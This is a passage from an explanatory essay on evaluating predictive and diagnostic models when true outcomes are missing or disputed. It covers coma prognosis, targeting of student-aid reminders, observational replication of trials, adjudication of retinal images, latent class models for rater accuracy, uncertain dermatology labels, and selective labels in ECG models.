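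It may be impossible for a good model to do well on both measures. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the data. Forty stayed on support, and 20 of those woke. The other 60 died after doctors withdrew support, and the experts gave them an average 5% chance of waking if support had continued. The best prediction is 50% for the first group and 5% for the second. But for a new patient like these, the doctor wants to know the chance of waking with continued support, whichever group the patient might have ended up in. If the experts are right, 3 of the 60 would have woken, for a total of 23 out of 100. The correct prediction is therefore 23%, which looks mediocre on both measures.

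More detailed data might reduce this conflict. Shen and colleagues deliberately gave their models a short list of early facts, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain. The experts saw brain scans and electrical recordings, which could help a model tell the two groups apart.

A model can also score well on distance from the experts' estimates by predicting a low chance of recovery for everyone, because most of the estimates are near zero. The researchers tested three other kinds of model with several of the earlier labeling methods. With all three, labeling every unknown case as a failure to recover produced predictions closer to the experts' estimates (0.128 to 0.147) than training on the experts' averages did (0.162 to 0.169). A developer who relied on this measure alone could choose a model trained as if every withdrawal was correct.

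Such a choice does the most harm to the minority of patients with better prospects. Strong alignment pushed predictions toward zero even for the 225 patients whom every expert had given more than a 1% chance. Shen and colleagues therefore report results for these patients separately, which makes the problem visible.

### Hospitals that rarely withdraw support

No New York judge released every defendant, but some hospitals continue life support for nearly every patient. *Explainable machine learning for neurological outcome prediction in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest survivors* reports that life support was withdrawn from about 2.7% of patients in one Korean registry. *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome* uses data from Korean patients who all received continued intensive care, so none of the deaths followed a decision to stop treatment.

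In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) used such hospitals to estimate what would have happened to patients elsewhere if support had continued. They took 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn support more than 72 hours after the arrest because of a poor neurological prognosis. They matched as many as they could with patients in South Korea and Italy whose support was not withdrawn. Matched patients were similar in age, in the circumstances of the arrest and in how many of the warning signs in European guidelines they had. A good outcome meant being independent in basic daily activities six months later.

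The results support the doctors for patients with two or more warning signs, for whom withdrawing life support seems to have prevented few good recoveries, if any. None of the 133 Korean and 69 Italian patients matched to these patients had a good outcome, although 15% of the Koreans and 25% of the Italians survived with severe disability.

When the researchers matched patients regardless of how many warning signs they had, 18% of the Korean and 26% of the Italian patients had a good outcome, compared with at most one of the patients whose doctors withdrew support. None of these good outcomes occurred in patients with two or more signs, so the rates among matched patients with fewer than two were about 37% in Korea and 46% in Italy. After adjusting for differences in risk, Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 17% to 18% of all 497 patients would have had a good outcome if their doctors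 had continued support.

That is much more optimistic than the panel, whose members all put the chance below 10% in 86% of cases. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the panel also reviewed patients who died of organ failure and many who died within 72 hours. Even so, the gap suggests the experts may have been too pessimistic.

The matching may also have made the patients' prospects look too good. Doctors in the trials could have noticed bad signs that the researchers did not match on. The median withdrawal came almost six days after the arrest, when the patient was still unconscious, but the researchers did not match on whether the Korean or Italian patient was still unconscious at that point. Any who had already woken would raise the estimate. Only 60% of the patients had a Korean match and 33% an Italian one, and those at the highest risk of withdrawal had few good matches.

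Comparing whole groups of patients does not settle whether withdrawal prevented good outcomes. In matched samples, 31% to 32% of patients had good outcomes, both in the trials and in the Korean and Italian hospitals. But if withdrawal prevented 88 good outcomes among the 2,768 eligible trial patients, it would have lowered the rate by only about three percentage points, and other differences between the hospitals could easily hide a drop that small.

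### Predicting something that can be checked

Schoeffer and colleagues would prefer developers in such cases to predict something observable that still helps the doctor, rather than recovery. A system could estimate how a panel of specialists would rate a patient, or how likely the specialists are to disagree. Evaluators could test these predictions by convening a panel.

The evaluation is therefore sound, but it does not answer the family's question. A perfect prediction of what experts would say includes any pessimism they share, and a busy doctor may mistake "most experts would give this patient less than 1%" for the patient's actual chance of waking. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that users who don't know exactly what a system predicts may gradually change the criteria they use to decide.

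Predicted disagreement seems more useful, because it gives doctors a reason to seek a second opinion or wait. European guidelines recommend further observation when the prognosis is uncertain. If a patient wakes during that time, the doctors learn that withdrawing life support would have been a mistake, which they could not have learned if the patient had died after withdrawal.

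## Reminders for student aid: testing predictions of who benefits

A college that reminds students to apply for financial aid may want to know which of them will apply because of the reminders. A model can predict this, but a student who gets the reminders and applies might have applied anyway. Because of Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference, evaluators can't score any individual prediction of benefit. Researchers in the coma study at least knew the outcomes of 960 patients, whereas predictions of benefit have no labeled cases at all.

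### Comparing groups instead of individuals

Evaluators can still test such predictions on groups of students:

1. They build the model on one set of students and keep another set for the test.
2. In the test set, a coin flip decides who gets reminders.
3. They sort the test students into groups by predicted benefit, using only information from before the reminders.
4. In each group, they subtract the application rate of students without reminders from the rate of students with them.
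5. They check whether the groups with the highest predicted benefit show the largest differences.

Because of the coin flip, each difference estimates the group's average benefit. The test must use students the model was not trained on, because otherwise the model will have learned some of their chance differences and will look better than it is.

The same test works for a ranking based on something other than benefit. Many organizations rank people by risk, meaning the chance of a bad outcome if nobody intervenes, because they can build a risk model from ordinary records. Suppose a college sorts 3,000 students by their predicted chance of applying without help, and reminds a random half of each group:

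| Predicted chance of applying unaided | Applied without reminders | Applied with reminders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 of 500 (10%) | 60 of 500 (12%) | 2 points |
| Middle | 200 of 500 (40%) | 275 of 500 (55%) | 15 points |
| High | 400 of 500 (80%) | 435 of 500 (87%) | 7 points |

The risk model predicts well which students will not apply without a reminder (AUROC 0.82). But the students at highest risk respond least to reminders. If the college can remind only 1,000 students, choosing those at highest risk will produce 20 extra applications, compared with 80 for a random choice and 150 for the middle-risk group. The AUROC does not measure the response to reminders, because it is calculated only from students who received none.

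### One number for a whole ranking

Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, describe a family of measures that can compare any two rankings, whether they are based on risk, benefit or a rule of thumb. The starting point is

average effect among the top-ranked share *u* − average effect among everyone.

In the example, the average effect among all students is 8 points. If the college ranks students by true benefit, the average effect in the top third is 15 points, so the difference from the overall average is 15 − 8 = 7. If it ranks them by risk, the average effect in the top third is only 2 points, and the difference is 2 − 8 = −6. The rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, is a weighted average of this difference over every possible top share *u*.

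One version, the Qini coefficient, is based on the Qini curve, which shows how many extra applications the college gets as it sends reminders further down the ranking. In the example, ranking students by benefit gives 150 extra applications after 1,000 students, 220 after 2,000 and 240 after all 3,000. Ranking them by risk gives 20, 170 and 240. A random order gives 80, 160 and 240, which lie on a straight line. The Qini coefficient is the area between the curve and that line. Averaged over all possible numbers of reminders, ranking by benefit yields about 43 more applications than a random order, and ranking by risk yields about 17 fewer.

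A coefficient near zero is harder to interpret because the ranking may be poor, or everyone may benefit by about the same amount, in which case no ranking could do better. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant evidence that some patients benefited more than others in two large trials of blood pressure treatment.

### Which students responded

US students must renew their Free Application for Federal Student Aid, or FAFSA, every year. In 2017 and 2018 the City University of New York and the nonprofit ideas42 tested text and email reminders on community college students who had not renewed by February. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) uses data from these tests, which cover more than 53,000 students, to compare ways of choosing whom to remind.

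The reminders raised the overall share of students who filed by the June priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 (6.4 percentage points) and from 38% to 50% in 2018 (12.1 points).

To predict each student's benefit, the researchers used a causal forest, which combines thousands of decision trees that split students into groups with different responses to the reminders. Its predictions were informative but noisy. In 2017, with data from before the spring semester, the quarter of students with the highest predicted benefit gained 4.9 points more than the lowest quarter, but the second-highest quarter gained 6.3 points more than the lowest. The predictions were also too spread out. Depending on the year and the data, a predicted difference of 10 points between students corresponded to a real one of about 5.5 to 8 points.

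Even a badly calibrated model can be good enough for choosing whom to remind. Athey and colleagues asked what would have happened in 2017 if the colleges had reminded only half of their students. They could estimate this for any half by combining the results of reminded students inside it with those of unreminded students outside it. Unlike in the Wisconsin bail trial, the action itself was assigned at random, so the data give a single estimate for any rule instead of bounds.

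Reminding a random half of students would have achieved 50% of the gain from reminding everyone. Choosing the half with the highest predicted benefit would have achieved about 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 77%). Choosing the half least likely to file on their own would have achieved less than a third.

A likely reason is that a reminder can prompt a student who already means to file, but does little for one who has dropped out or has no plans to return. The opposite ranking, which puts the students most likely to file first, performed well. Both rankings use the same risk model and seem plausible beforehand, so a college without an experiment could easily have picked the wrong one.

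The best method also used the risk model, but combined it with the assumption that reminders multiply every student's odds of filing by the same factor. If the factor is 4/3, a student's chance rises from 5% to 6.6%, from 40% to 47%, or from 95% to 96.2%, so students with middling chances gain most. The researchers then needed to estimate only each student's chance of filing without a reminder, which is fairly easy to predict, and one number for the effect of reminders. Choosing half the students this way would have achieved about 75% of the full gain. Although the common factor is assumed, the trial tests the resulting ranking.

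Predicting who would benefit had little practical value for the colleges. Reminders cost little to send, and the researchers found no sign that reminders put anyone off, so a college could remind everyone. Some colleges may care more about students who are unlikely to file, and the useful finding for them is that these students need a different kind of help.

Ranking by risk doesn't always do so badly. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) examined five other randomized trials, on subjects from grants for poor families in India to acupuncture for headaches. Ranking by risk tended to do better than chance, although the difference was within the margin of error in every trial. Ranking by predicted benefit was significantly better than ranking by risk in only one, a trial of class sizes in Tennessee. When the researchers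 let the model use part of the real outcomes in advance, which no actual user could do, ranking by benefit did better than ranking by risk in all five. The problem was therefore the data, since most trials are too small or record too little about each person to predict who will benefit.

### LaLonde's test of methods without an experiment

Most organizations have no trial. They have records of people who received some form of help and people who did not, and someone chose who got it. Researchers can compare people with similar records, but they must assume that the choice of who got help among those people was as good as random.

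In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde found a way to test this assumption. A US program called National Supported Work had chosen people with very poor job prospects at random from a larger group and given them up to a year of training. According to the trial, training raised 1978 earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men. LaLonde set aside the randomized control group, replaced it with people from national surveys, and checked whether the standard statistical methods of the time could recover those figures.

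They mostly failed. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) recounts that the estimates varied widely and often suggested that training had greatly reduced earnings. The groups already differed greatly before the training. Men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while men in the two surveys had earned $14,000 and $19,000.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba obtained much better results by discarding survey members who did not resemble the trainees. They used a subset of 185 male trainees with an extra year of earnings records. The trial showed a gain of $1,794 for this subset, and their estimates came close to that figure. *Fragility in Average Treatment Effect on the Treated under Limited Covariate Support* (2025) also attributes the original failure to the lack of comparable people in the surveys, and argues that the failure does not show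 that observational methods are inherently flawed.

Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten estimation methods, most of them modern. Once they restricted the data to comparable people, the methods largely agreed with one another. The estimates based on one survey also agreed with the trial. Those based on the other survey were all negative, whereas the trial showed a small gain, but they were too imprecise for the difference to be statistically significant. Most estimates for LaLonde's original sample of men were also negative.

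A placebo test suggests that the successful match was partly luck. The researchers used the same methods to estimate the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before it began. The true effect had to be zero, but every method found a large negative one, even among comparable people. The trainees evidently differed from the survey members in ways that the remaining records did not capture. This kind of check does not require a trial. A study of lottery winners, with six years of earlier earnings for each person, passed it easily.

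Predictions of who benefits were even less reliable than estimates of the average effect. In the trial data, the predicted effects for different trainees ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the survey that gave the right average, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter were negative. Restricting the data to comparable people narrowed the range but did not remove the problem. A correct average effect is weak evidence that a model can identify who should get the training.

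Researchers still use the same data to test new methods. *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons* (2026), for example, chooses the comparison group by people's expected earnings without training.

### Reproducing drug trials from insurance records

LaLonde examined one program, while the RCT-DUPLICATE project tried to reproduce 32 drug trials from the records of US health insurers. The team copied each trial's rules about patients, drugs and outcomes as closely as the records allowed (Wang and Schneeweiss 2023, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). They matched patients who started one drug with patients who started the alternative, balancing more than 100 characteristics. They registered each plan before looking at the results, and they finished two of the analyses before the corresponding trials had reported.

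The adjustments could make a large difference. In one trial of a diabetes drug, patients on the drug had cardiovascular events at 0.87 times the rate of the others. The raw insurance records gave a ratio of 0.57, which greatly overstated the drug's benefit, but matching brought it to 0.82. Matching failed to reproduce the result of a trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease. The trial found a ratio of 0.85, a clear benefit, while the matched records gave 1.13, an apparent harm.

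The table shows how often the two kinds of study agreed. The team had already seen the results when it divided the trials by how closely it could copy their designs, so the difference between the last two columns is less certain than it looks.

| Measure of agreement | All 32 trials | 16 closely copied | 16 loosely copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the estimated effects | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
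| Same conclusion about statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate from records inside the trial's confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The last measure makes it easy for imprecise studies to count as agreeing. In a trial of a kidney disease drug, the ratio was 0.61. The ratio from the records was 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 1.26. The pair counts as agreeing even though that interval is compatible with either a large benefit or a moderate harm.

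The team had also chosen trials that seemed possible to reproduce. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, reviewed a broader set of 106 pairs of trials and imitations, including most of the team's pairs. The correlation between trial and imitation results was only 0.58 overall, but 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the imitation closely copied the trial's design. In 79% of pairs, the difference between the two results could have been due to chance. These figures may be too favorable, because researchers made the imitations after the trial results were published and may not have published some imitations that failed to match.

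Some disagreements arise because the two studies address slightly different questions. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a follow-up to RCT-DUPLICATE, linked much of the disagreement to three features of the trials: treatment that began in a hospital, where insurance claims do not record it; a requirement that patients stop an earlier drug on entering the trial; and drugs that take a long time to work. An evaluator can look for such features in advance. But all these comparisons concern average effects, and the job-training data show that a method can estimate the average effect correctly and still be wrong about who benefits.

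### How many people an action helps or harms

As with Zeus's family and the heart transplants, even a perfect trial cannot show how many people an action helps or harms. The 2017 reminders raised filing from 37% to 43%. They may have persuaded 6% of students to file and affected nobody else, or they may have persuaded 26% and annoyed another 20% into not filing.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives bounds for the share of people whom an action harms. If *p*₀ is the rate of good outcomes without the action and *p*₁ the rate with it, the share harmed is at least *p*₀ − *p*₁ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p*₀ and 1 − *p*₁. The upper limit holds because a harmed person must have a good outcome without the action and a bad one with it. For the reminders, the share harmed is between 0 and 37%, and the share helped, which must be 6 points higher, is between 6% and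 43%.

Information about individuals narrows these bounds. In the invented example with 3,000 students, the overall rates of 43% and 51% mean that up to 43% of students could have been harmed. Calculating the upper limit separately for each group gives 10% for the low group, 40% for the middle and 13% for the high, an average of 21%. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that two correctly chosen groups are enough to reach the best possible limit. In the example, combining the low and middle groups still gives 21%. But the bounds shrink to a single figure only if, within each group of similar people, everyone has the same outcome with the action or everyone has the same outcome without it.

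A predicted benefit of 15 points is therefore the chance that the reminders help minus the chance that they harm, not just the chance that they help. In the middle group, those chances could be 15% and 0%, or 55% and 40%. It is reasonable to assume that reminders harm almost nobody, so the first pair is about right. That assumption would be much harder to defend for a drug with serious side effects.

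## Eye and skin images: building a reference answer from specialists

Unlike a reminder's effect on a student's mind, a small hemorrhage in the eye can be seen in a photograph. But evaluators of medical image models often have only doctors' opinions of the same images to compare the models with, and the doctors disagree. The evaluators must therefore choose a reference standard, the procedure whose result they will treat as correct.

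Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it is a leading cause of vision loss. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Patients graded moderate or worse need to see a specialist. A mild grade can depend on a few microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels that look like red dots. Earlier studies of such grading found kappas of only 0.40 to 0.65.

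### Majority vote and discussion

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared majority vote with adjudication as ways of combining several grades into one. Three retina specialists first graded 1,813 photographs separately. For adjudication, they then discussed every image on which they had disagreed until they settled on a single grade. This takes far more time than a majority vote on the original grades.

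Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 images (6%), raising it on 97 of them. Most of the eyes were healthy, so these changes affected a large share of the diseased ones. The final consensus rated 210 images moderate or worse. The majority vote had missed 25 of them (12%), and the individual specialists had missed between 18% and 26%. The majority had also called 58 of the 125 mild cases healthy. False alarms were rare. A specialist who spots a faint dot will be outvoted by two colleagues who overlooked it, but can point it out in a discussion.

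Three general ophthalmologists graded the same images, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases in which their majority grade differed from the consensus. The most common cause of disagreement was a missed microaneurysm (69 cases), followed by marks from dust or the camera lens that looked like lesions (39) and confusion between a microaneurysm and a hemorrhage (30).

Other disagreements were about definitions. The retina specialists found that the official scale did not define exactly where moderate disease becomes severe, so they agreed on more precise rules. They had also used different rules for macular edema, a swelling near the center of the retina. Some counted fatty deposits up to two disc diameters from the center, and others only up to one (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye). The final grades use the wider rule for the images used to tune the model and the narrower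 rule for those used to test it. The correct grade for an eye with deposits between the two limits therefore depends on which convention is used.

A consensus can also depend on which specialists took part. One specialist's original grades matched the consensus more closely than the other two specialists' grades did (a weighted kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.82 and 0.80). That specialist may have been the most accurate or just the most persuasive. The comparison also favors all three specialists over any outside model, because they helped set the consensus.

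The choice of reference standard affected the measured accuracy of Krause and colleagues' model. These are its AUROCs for detecting moderate or worse disease:

| Version of the model | Scored against majority vote | Scored against consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The two earlier versions scored higher against the majority vote than against the consensus. The majority vote also hid much of the improvement in detecting mild disease. Sharper images raised the AUROC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by only about 0.01 against the majority vote. A likely reason is that a microaneurysm may fill a single pixel in the original images and about seven in the sharper ones. Detecting microaneurysms doesn't improve a model's score if the eyes are labeled healthy.

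Adjudicating a whole training set would be very expensive. Krause and colleagues adjudicated only 3,737 of their development images, about 0.2%, and used this subset to choose the model's settings.

Knowing in advance which images need discussion would also help. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained models to predict from a photograph how much doctors would disagree about it. They tested the models on adjudicated images, most of which also had more than ten individual grades. The best models ranked the images by how far a single doctor was likely to depart from the consensus, and did so about as accurately as a ranking based on five doctors' actual grades. For disagreements about whether a patient needed a specialist, the best models had an AUROC of 0.86.

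These models predicted disagreement directly, which worked better than the more obvious approach of predicting the grade and measuring how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose two patients have identical photographs, but their doctors also know their medical histories. Every doctor grades one patient as healthy and the other as moderate. A model given only the photographs will assign each grade a 50% chance, which looks like strong disagreement, even though the doctors agree about both patients.

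### Estimating error rates without a reference answer

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how often each rater is wrong when nobody knows the right answer to any case. Their method is a latent class model, in which the true answer is a hidden category that explains why raters agree as often as they do.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each decide whether 1,000 photographs show disease. All three agree on 440. Carl is outvoted on 300, Ben on 140 and Ana on 120. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that half the eyes are diseased and that each doctor is equally accurate on diseased and healthy eyes. The estimation runs in a loop:

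1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer. This makes Ana right on 880 images (88%), Ben on 860 (86%) and Carl on 700 (70%).
2. Use these accuracies to work out how likely the majority is to be right in each kind of split. When Ben and Carl outvote Ana, either they are right and she is wrong (0.12 × 0.86 × 0.70 = 0.072) or she is right and they are wrong (0.88 × 0.14 × 0.30 = 0.037). The majority therefore has a 66% chance of being right. The chance is 74% when Ben is outvoted, 95% when Carl is outvoted and 99% when all three agree.
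3. Recalculate each doctor's accuracy with these chances as partial credit. Ana now gets 34% credit for each image on which she was outvoted. The new estimates are 86% for Ana, 84% for Ben and 63% for Carl.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing, which happens at 90%, 80% and 60%.

With these final estimates, Ana has a 60% chance of being right when the other two outvote her, so the method uses her answer instead of the majority's. The evidence for the estimates is how often each pair of doctors agrees. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of images, Ana and Carl on 58%, and Ben and Carl on 56%. If the doctors make their mistakes independently and do better than chance, only the estimated accuracies would produce those three rates.

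The full method estimates each doctor's accuracy on diseased and healthy eyes separately, and the share of eyes that are diseased. With three doctors, that makes seven unknowns. Their answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 100%, so the data provide exactly seven independent numbers. Two doctors would provide only three numbers for five unknowns. Hui and Walter solved this problem in 1980 by applying the same two tests to two populations, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists their method's assumptions: the disease is more common in one population than in the other, each test works equally well in both, and the tests make their errors independently.

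The method can fail badly if the doctors' errors are not independent. Suppose Ben and Carl trained together and always give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, while Ana is right 90% of the time. All three then agree on 740 images, and Ana is outvoted on 260. The first step scores Ben and Carl as right on every image and Ana as right on 74%. The loop stops there because these figures fit the data perfectly. The method has ranked the best doctor last, and no one could detect the mistake from the data.

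Raters and tests often share errors, because a mild case is harder for all of them to detect. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests on 500 people, with shared errors among four of the tests. Models that assumed independence gave biased estimates. Treating the fifth test as perfect, a simpler approach, also gave biased estimates and underestimated the specificity of the others by at least 10%. When a reference test misses a case, a better test's correct detection is counted as a false positive. The same happens when an AI model detects a lesion that its reference panel missed.

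Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for shared errors even when their presence is uncertain, since this reduces precision only slightly. But their model still relied on a fifth test whose errors were independent of the rest. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that the extra terms for shared errors can leave a model with more unknowns than the data can determine. The analyst must then decide which raters share mistakes. When several doctors look at the same photograph, a speck of dust on it could mislead them all, so it is hard to be confident that any of them errs independently.

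### Keeping the doubt in the reference answer

Discussion helped with the retinal images because someone had often overlooked an answer that was visible in the image, but a photograph of a skin problem may not contain the answer. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) introduced a dataset with about 420 possible conditions. Confirming every diagnosis in a laboratory was impractical, so the dataset's reference answers combine several dermatologists' ranked lists of possible diagnoses.

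Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, give an example from this dataset. Six dermatologists looked at a dark spot. Four listed hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and five listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The usual method gives a condition one point each time it is ranked first, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. If tied conditions share a rank, hemangioma wins by about 3.5 points to 3.3 and becomes the label. A model that names three possible conditions counts as correct if hemangioma is among them, even if it leaves out melanoma.

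Stutz and colleagues replace the single label with a range of plausible answers:

1. They choose how much to trust the dermatologists.
2. They use a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities for the possible conditions, all reasonably compatible with the dermatologists' lists. The less they trust the dermatologists, the more these sets vary.
3. They check how often the most probable condition in a set is among the model's three answers.

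One classifier named hemangioma but not melanoma, and scored 0.70 on this case with one statistical model and 0.52 with another. A second classifier named both and scored 1.00 and 0.99 with the same two models. The classifiers would have tied if they had been judged by the hemangioma label alone.

Over the whole test set, classifiers typically looked more accurate when scored against the usual single labels than when scored with this method. With a medium level of trust, at least a quarter of cases had no clear top diagnosis. A classifier's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on which of the 1,000 sets the researchers used. For comparison, *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) reports that a similar classifier had the right label among its top three answers in 72.6% of the 1,949 test cases. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for that figure is also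 about 4 points wide. Uncertainty from the labels can therefore be as large as uncertainty from the sample size, but most evaluations report only the uncertainty from the sample size.

Recruiting more dermatologists would remove only part of this uncertainty. If 60% of all dermatologists would say hemangioma and 40% melanoma, a large enough panel would establish that hemangioma is the more common answer, but the spot would be just as ambiguous. Stutz and colleagues therefore also checked whether a classifier's top two or three conditions matched the whole set of leading diagnoses. Scores fell sharply, and the ranking of the classifiers changed.

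The researchers can't determine from any data how much to trust the dermatologists, so they report results for a range of trust levels. At complete trust, the method gives the usual single label. The method also can't detect a melanoma that every dermatologist missed, because it takes all the plausible answers from their lists.

Two other dermatologists informally reviewed the most uncertain cases and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. Discussion would probably not have resolved many of these cases, and it may also fail to resolve disagreement when experts apply different standards.

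### Scoring a model against the spread of opinion

If the doctors disagree, it seems unfair to expect a model to agree with all of them. In *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) divide a model's average agreement with the doctors by the doctors' average agreement with one another. A ratio above 1 means the model agrees with the doctors more, on average, than they agree with one another.

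Seven physicians were asked to read 360 conversations between a doctor and an actor playing a patient, and to give three possible diagnoses for each. In half of the conversations, an AI model played the doctor. On the first diagnosis, the language model DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.15, GPT-4o scored 1.13 and Llama-405B scored 0.88. These models are old, but the measure would work the same way for new ones.

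A ratio above 1 is not evidence that a model is better than the doctors. Suppose that in every case 60% of doctors give one diagnosis and 40% give another. Two randomly chosen doctors agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always gives the more popular diagnosis agrees with a random doctor 60% of the time, so its ratio is 0.60 / 0.52, or 1.15. It would get the same ratio even if the popular diagnosis were always wrong. In at least half of the conversations, the actor followed a script about a particular disease. The researchers could have used that disease as an answer from outside the panel, but they did not use it in their ratios.

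Disagreement can also make a weak model look as good as an expert. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, explain this with a biased coin. If 60% of radiologists see fluid in a lung X-ray, the majority label is "fluid", and another radiologist has about a 60% chance of matching it. On 100 such images, an excellent radiologist will score about 60 and a random guesser about 50. The radiologist's chance of scoring 80 or more is less than 1 in 50,000. If 90% of radiologists agree on each image, the expected scores are 90 and 50, and the difference in skill is obvious.

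The researchers tested this on 500 chest X-rays labeled by five radiologists, then compared those labels with the judgments of three other radiologists. When the five were unanimous, the other three agreed with their label 95% of the time. When the five split three to two, the other three agreed with the majority label 63% of the time, close to the predicted 60%.

The gap between people and AI models followed the same pattern. In one task, which was to spot medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, Elangovan and colleagues measured performance with F1. This score combines the share of real devices found with the share of reported devices that are real, and a perfect result is 1. On unanimous images, the radiologists scored 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 both scored more than 0.22 lower. On images with a three-to-two split, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76. Combining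 the two kinds of image would hide how far the models trailed the radiologists on the unanimous ones.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This makes poor models easier to identify, but it can't identify a very good one on the disputed images, because a radiologist or model that is right when most radiologists are wrong will lose points. Doctors also need the most help with these disputed images.

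### When only some patients get the definitive test

Better evidence about disputed images has to come from outside the panel. A biopsy can show whether a dark spot is melanoma, and a patient's later health can show whether a doctor missed something serious. But doctors do not order biopsies for spots that look harmless. *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* says that giving an invasive or risky definitive test to apparently healthy people is "neither practical nor ethical". Evaluating a diagnostic method only on patients who received the definitive test leads to an error called verification bias, which is the medical version of the selective labels problem in the bail data.

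Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a severe case of this problem in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The models were meant to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks. Confirming a blocked artery requires angiography, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries and take X-rays. In the emergency department data, patients had angiography in 2,437 visits and neither angiography nor a stress test in another 65,854.

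The researchers trained three models on the patients who had angiography to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. On such patients, the AUROCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. The untested patients had no angiography result, so the researchers checked whether they died or had another serious heart problem within 30 days. For these patients, the AUROCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than chance, so patients the models rated as safer tended to do worse.

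An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one:

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, all patients | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Diseased, tested patients | 90 of 120 (75%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Diseased, untested patients | 10 of 880 (1%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Doctors test most patients with an abnormal ECG. They test someone with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as severe chest pain or an abnormal blood test, and they are usually right to worry. A model trained on the tested patients will therefore learn that a normal ECG is a sign of higher risk. It will also do well when evaluated on tested patients, because the pattern is real among them, even though a normal ECG is a sign of lower risk among untested patients.

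If this explanation is right, the problem should be worst for forms of the disease that often don't show up on an ECG. Schubert and colleagues tested this by taking models trained on data from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient had had angiography, and applying them to the untested patients in the emergency department data. A model trained to recognize completely blocked arteries, which usually affect the ECG, had an AUROC of 0.709 for serious heart problems or death. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUROC of 0.310. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest risk scores from the angina model, 34.3% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores.

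Later outcomes cover everyone, but they are only a proxy for the missed disease. Many people with a missed blockage have no serious problem within a month, and some patients die of something else. Doctors may also have decided against angiography for very frail patients because the procedure was too risky. Such patients would have a high death rate whatever their ECGs showed, which could explain part of the reversal. The difference between the blocked-artery and angina models is harder to explain this way, because the researchers tested both on the same patients.

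In the researchers' simulations, reweighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones did not fix the problem when the weights used only the ECG. It worked when the weights also used the information that had led doctors to order the test, but real records may not contain that information.

The problem is easier to avoid when the definitive test is harmless. Diagnosing macular edema usually requires a three-dimensional view of the retina, so Krause and colleagues suggest adding optical coherence tomography, a light-based scan, to the reference standard. Researchers could scan every patient, including those whose photographs look healthy to all three specialists.

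## Mental health and medical advice: when experts apply different standards

Psychiatrists diagnose conditions such as depression and schizophrenia from what patients tell them and how patients behave. They use laboratory tests mainly to rule out other illnesses, and for most of the conditions they treat they have no equivalent of the retinal scan. Evaluators of AI advice on mental health must therefore rely on clinicians' opinions, which can differ even when no clinician has overlooked anything.

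### How often psychiatrists agree

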